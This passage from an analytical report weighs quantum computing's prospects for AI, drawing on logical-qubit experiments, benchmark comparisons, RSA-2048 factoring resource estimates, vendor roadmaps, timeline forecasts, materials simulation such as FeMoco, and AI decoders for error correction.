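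Other experiments had more logical qubits but discarded many of their runs. In *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026) used all 98 of Helios's physical qubits to make 48 logical ones. The machine corrected some errors, but about 38% of runs had errors it could detect but not correct. If every round lost that share of the remaining runs, fewer than 1% would survive ten rounds.

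IBM and the University of Chicago went further in this direction, running a 64-qubit calculation on 76 physical qubits with error detection alone (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, 2026). About 4 runs in 10,000 passed the checks, and a calculation twice as long would keep only about one run in seven million. The researchers believe no ordinary computer could feasibly simulate the calculation. Others had simulated an earlier version in about 159 hours of computing on H100 chips, which would cost roughly $320 to rent. Rojas (*A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, 2026) describes a later version with 70 logical qubits as error-corrected, but the published method only detects errors.

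The number of logical qubits is therefore a poor guide to what a machine can compute. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest program that each machine could run with reasonable accuracy, and how fast it ran. Many of the researchers work for Quantinuum, whose machines ran the largest programs.

| Machine | Largest program (operations) | Operations per second |
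|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error-corrected logical qubits | 40 | 4.9 |

Helios is slow partly because it physically moves its atoms and has to keep cooling them. It ran much smaller programs with error correction than without it. The test used a simple error-correcting code, and better ones exist, but the overhead of error correction still outweighs its benefits for whole programs. At 4.9 operations a second, Helios is about 2,000 times slower than the quantum computer in the earlier break-even example, which already needed 30,000 years to catch up with a large AI cluster.

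### What breaking an encryption key would take

The best-studied benchmark for a useful quantum computer is breaking the widely used RSA encryption with a 2,048-bit key. The key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with just under a million physical qubits could find them in less than a week. Gidney assumed an error rate of 0.1% per operation and one round of error checks every microsecond. In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå had estimated that it would take 20 million qubits.

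The calculation needs 1,399 logical qubits and about 700 million Toffoli gates, each of which flips one bit if two others are both 1, and it would have to be repeated about ten times. Proctor and colleagues convert this into 250 million operations on their own scale, about 100,000 times as many as Helios can perform. Willow is already fast enough to finish in five days, but it lacks the necessary size and accuracy.

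We can infer little from this benchmark about training a neural network. Factoring has an exponential speedup because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern, which a quantum computer can find by making the wrong answers cancel. The input is 256 bytes, compared with about 33 terabytes for Llama 3.1's training text, and the output is a pair of numbers that anyone can check by multiplying them.

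Gidney's computer would be extremely slow at ordinary arithmetic. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes at least 256 Toffoli gates. The computer would perform about 7 billion of these gates in five days, enough for at most 27 million multiplications. One Nvidia Rubin chip can do that many in about 14 nanoseconds.

### Roadmaps and how earlier ones turned out

IBM plans to finish a fault-tolerant machine called Starling in 2029. It would have about 200 logical qubits and run 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. Breaking the RSA key would take seven times as many logical qubits and operations. IBM's 2025 roadmap also includes a machine with 2,000 logical qubits in 2033, which would be about large enough to break the key. Quantinuum expects to have a fault-tolerant machine by 2029. Microsoft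 is building a computer called Magne in Copenhagen with Atom Computing, and expects it to be the first general-purpose commercial machine to offer logical qubits on demand.

IBM has generally met the targets it kept, but it has dropped others. In 2020 it promised a 1,121-qubit chip by 2023, and it delivered one. In 2022 it promised a 4,158-qubit machine in 2025, but it then put accuracy ahead of size, and the Nighthawk chip it introduced in 2025 had 120 qubits. IBM then promised that Nighthawk would run 7,500 operations by the end of 2026. In September it announced a version that does so, as Dotson (2026) reports in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*. IBM's count is not comparable with Proctor's because they come from different tests. IBM plans to link two 520-qubit chips in 2027. In a test this year, links between chips were 99.4%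 accurate, and the target is 99.9%.

Starling is a much bigger step because it needs error correction that works at scale. The standard method uses hundreds of physical qubits for each logical one, so IBM has chosen denser codes in which several logical qubits share the same physical qubits. *Breakeven demonstration of quantum low-density parity-check codes* (2026) describes an early test of such a code on another group's superconducting chip. The test encoded 4 logical qubits in 18 physical ones, with an error rate of about 9% per logical qubit per round. Running 100 million operations requires an error rate of roughly one in 100 million or lower, which is about ten million times lower than in that test.

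Even if every company meets its roadmap, these machines will be small compared with those discussed in the previous section. Hoefler and colleagues compared a single AI chip with a hypothetical quantum computer that had 10,000 logical qubits, fifty times as many as Starling.

### Forecasts

Proctor and colleagues used older test results to estimate that the size of the largest program a machine can run has doubled about every 1.4 years for Quantinuum and every 2.1 years for IBM. At those rates, quantum computers would be able to break the RSA key between 2050 and 2070. Some roadmaps imply they will do so in the early 2030s, which would require progress about four times as fast. Progress could speed up that much because the trend describes machines without error correction. Once error correction works well, a modest number of extra qubits can make far longer programs possible. Without it,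 programs will probably stop growing at around 10,000 operations.

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), Jaime Sevilla and the physicist Jess Riedel extrapolated the number of physical qubits and their error rates. They assumed that both would keep improving exponentially, which they considered optimistic. They gave less than a 5% chance that superconducting machines would demonstrate fault-tolerant computing, even as a proof of concept, before 2026, and less than a 5% chance that a quantum computer able to break a 2,048-bit RSA key would exist before 2039.

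The first forecast has roughly held up. By the end of 2025, superconducting machines had logical qubits that outlasted their physical ones and could perform a few basic operations, but they had not run a long error-corrected calculation. The forecast for 2039 looks less reliable because it was based only on hardware. Gidney's improved method reduced the number of qubits needed by a factor of 20, which is equivalent to more than four doublings of machine size.

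In *Quantum Computing and AI Infrastructure*, EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecasts that GPUs will remain the main hardware for AI until at least the middle of the century. EPRI reasons that training consists of huge amounts of repetitive arithmetic, which suits GPUs but not quantum computers. It expects quantum computers to help with some optimisation and matrix calculations in 20 to 30 years. Its reasoning agrees with the research on quantum algorithms, but EPRI also projects that about 10% of AI infrastructure will eventually be quantum, and it gives no data or method for that figure. The share seems high, since most of the uses EPRI lists, such as cryptography and simulating molecules, are not AI.

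The market research firm Gartner predicted in August 2026 that no large business AI workload will run on quantum hardware by 2028. It also expects quantum computers to have too few logical qubits for economically viable AI through 2030 (Davison, 2026, *AI workloads won’t run at scale on quantum hardware soon*). Gartner's reasons are that hardware, error correction, software and algorithms all need to improve, and that no peer-reviewed study has found a quantum advantage on AI work that companies actually do. The 2028 prediction is cautious, since even IBM and Quantinuum don't promise fault-tolerant machines before about 2029. It still contradicts Gelsinger's two-year timeline, at least for AI. Gartner also warns that products sold as "quantum AI" mostly run on ordinary chips, so some vendors may wrongly claim that the prediction has failed.

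### Better materials for ordinary chips

Quantum computers could also help AI indirectly, by finding materials for better transistors, memory or batteries. Simulating electrons is one of the few tasks where researchers expect a very large quantum speedup. An orbital, a region that electrons can occupy in a molecule, can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold one of each. That makes four possibilities, so a molecule with 54 relevant orbitals has up to 4^54, or about 3 × 10^32, arrangements of electrons. A quantum computer can represent them all with 108 logical qubits, plus more for the calculation.

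The standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of metal and sulphur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The larger version that Proctor and colleagues consider needs 1,459 logical qubits and a billion Toffoli gates, slightly more than breaking the RSA key would. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that a 54-orbital version would take 6,808 physical qubits and 23.6 hours. Cat qubits suppress one of the two main kinds of error by design, so they need less error correction, but nobody has built a machine with thousands of them.

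FeMoco is relevant to fertiliser, not chips. Its electrons influence one another so strongly that the usual approximations are unreliable. Those approximations work much better for silicon, copper and many other chip materials, so a quantum computer would help less with them. It could help more with some magnetic or superconducting materials that might make good memory or switches.

A promising simulation would still be far from a product. Researchers would have to make the material, build working devices from it, and fit it into a manufacturing process with hundreds of steps without ruining the other parts of the chip. Intel began mass-producing transistors with hafnium-based insulation in 2007, about ten years after serious research on it began. A team at Berkeley made the first FinFETs, transistors with a raised channel, in the late 1990s, and Intel started selling chips with them in 2012.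 Chip printing with extreme ultraviolet light reached mass production in 2019, more than thirty years after the first experiments.

If a quantum computer identified a better transistor material in 2030, factories would therefore be unlikely to use it before about 2040. That would be too late to help with a training run of 10^28 FLOP, which ordinary chips should reach by 2032 even if spending stops growing. The material could help with a run of 10^32 FLOP if growth slows in stages, because the largest runs would then not reach that size until about 2048. Better batteries found the same way could help data centres run on solar power, but electricity is already a small part of the cost of AI computing.

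### Data for ordinary models

Researchers could also use quantum computers to calculate the properties of molecules accurately, then train ordinary AI models on the results. The trained models would run on normal chips and could predict the properties of similar molecules in seconds.

At 23.6 hours per energy, one quantum computer would calculate about 370 energies a year for molecules as hard as FeMoco, and more for smaller molecules. Open Molecules 2025, a dataset that Meta released for training chemistry models, contains more than 100 million approximate calculations from ordinary computers. A few hundred very accurate results could still be valuable, because developers can train a model on the approximate data first and then use the accurate data to correct its errors. This would improve AI models of chemistry but do little for language models, which learn from trillions of words.

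### AI in quantum research

AI is already helping researchers build quantum computers. One difficult task is decoding, which means using error checks to work out which errors have occurred. The most accurate decoder that Lavasani and colleagues used on Helios is generally too slow to keep up with a running program, so they trained two neural networks, one of them a Transformer, on simulated errors. On an Nvidia H100, both networks processed each round of checks about ten times faster than Helios produces them. They were about as accurate as the slow decoder on the largest logical qubit, but failed roughly twice as often on a smaller one. The researchers ran them on recorded data, so the networks have yet to correct errors during a calculation.

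More capable AI could speed up quantum research much more, by designing better codes, algorithms and hardware. Useful quantum computers might then arrive well before the trends suggest. But that AI would have been trained on ordinary chips, so it would have reached that level without quantum computers.
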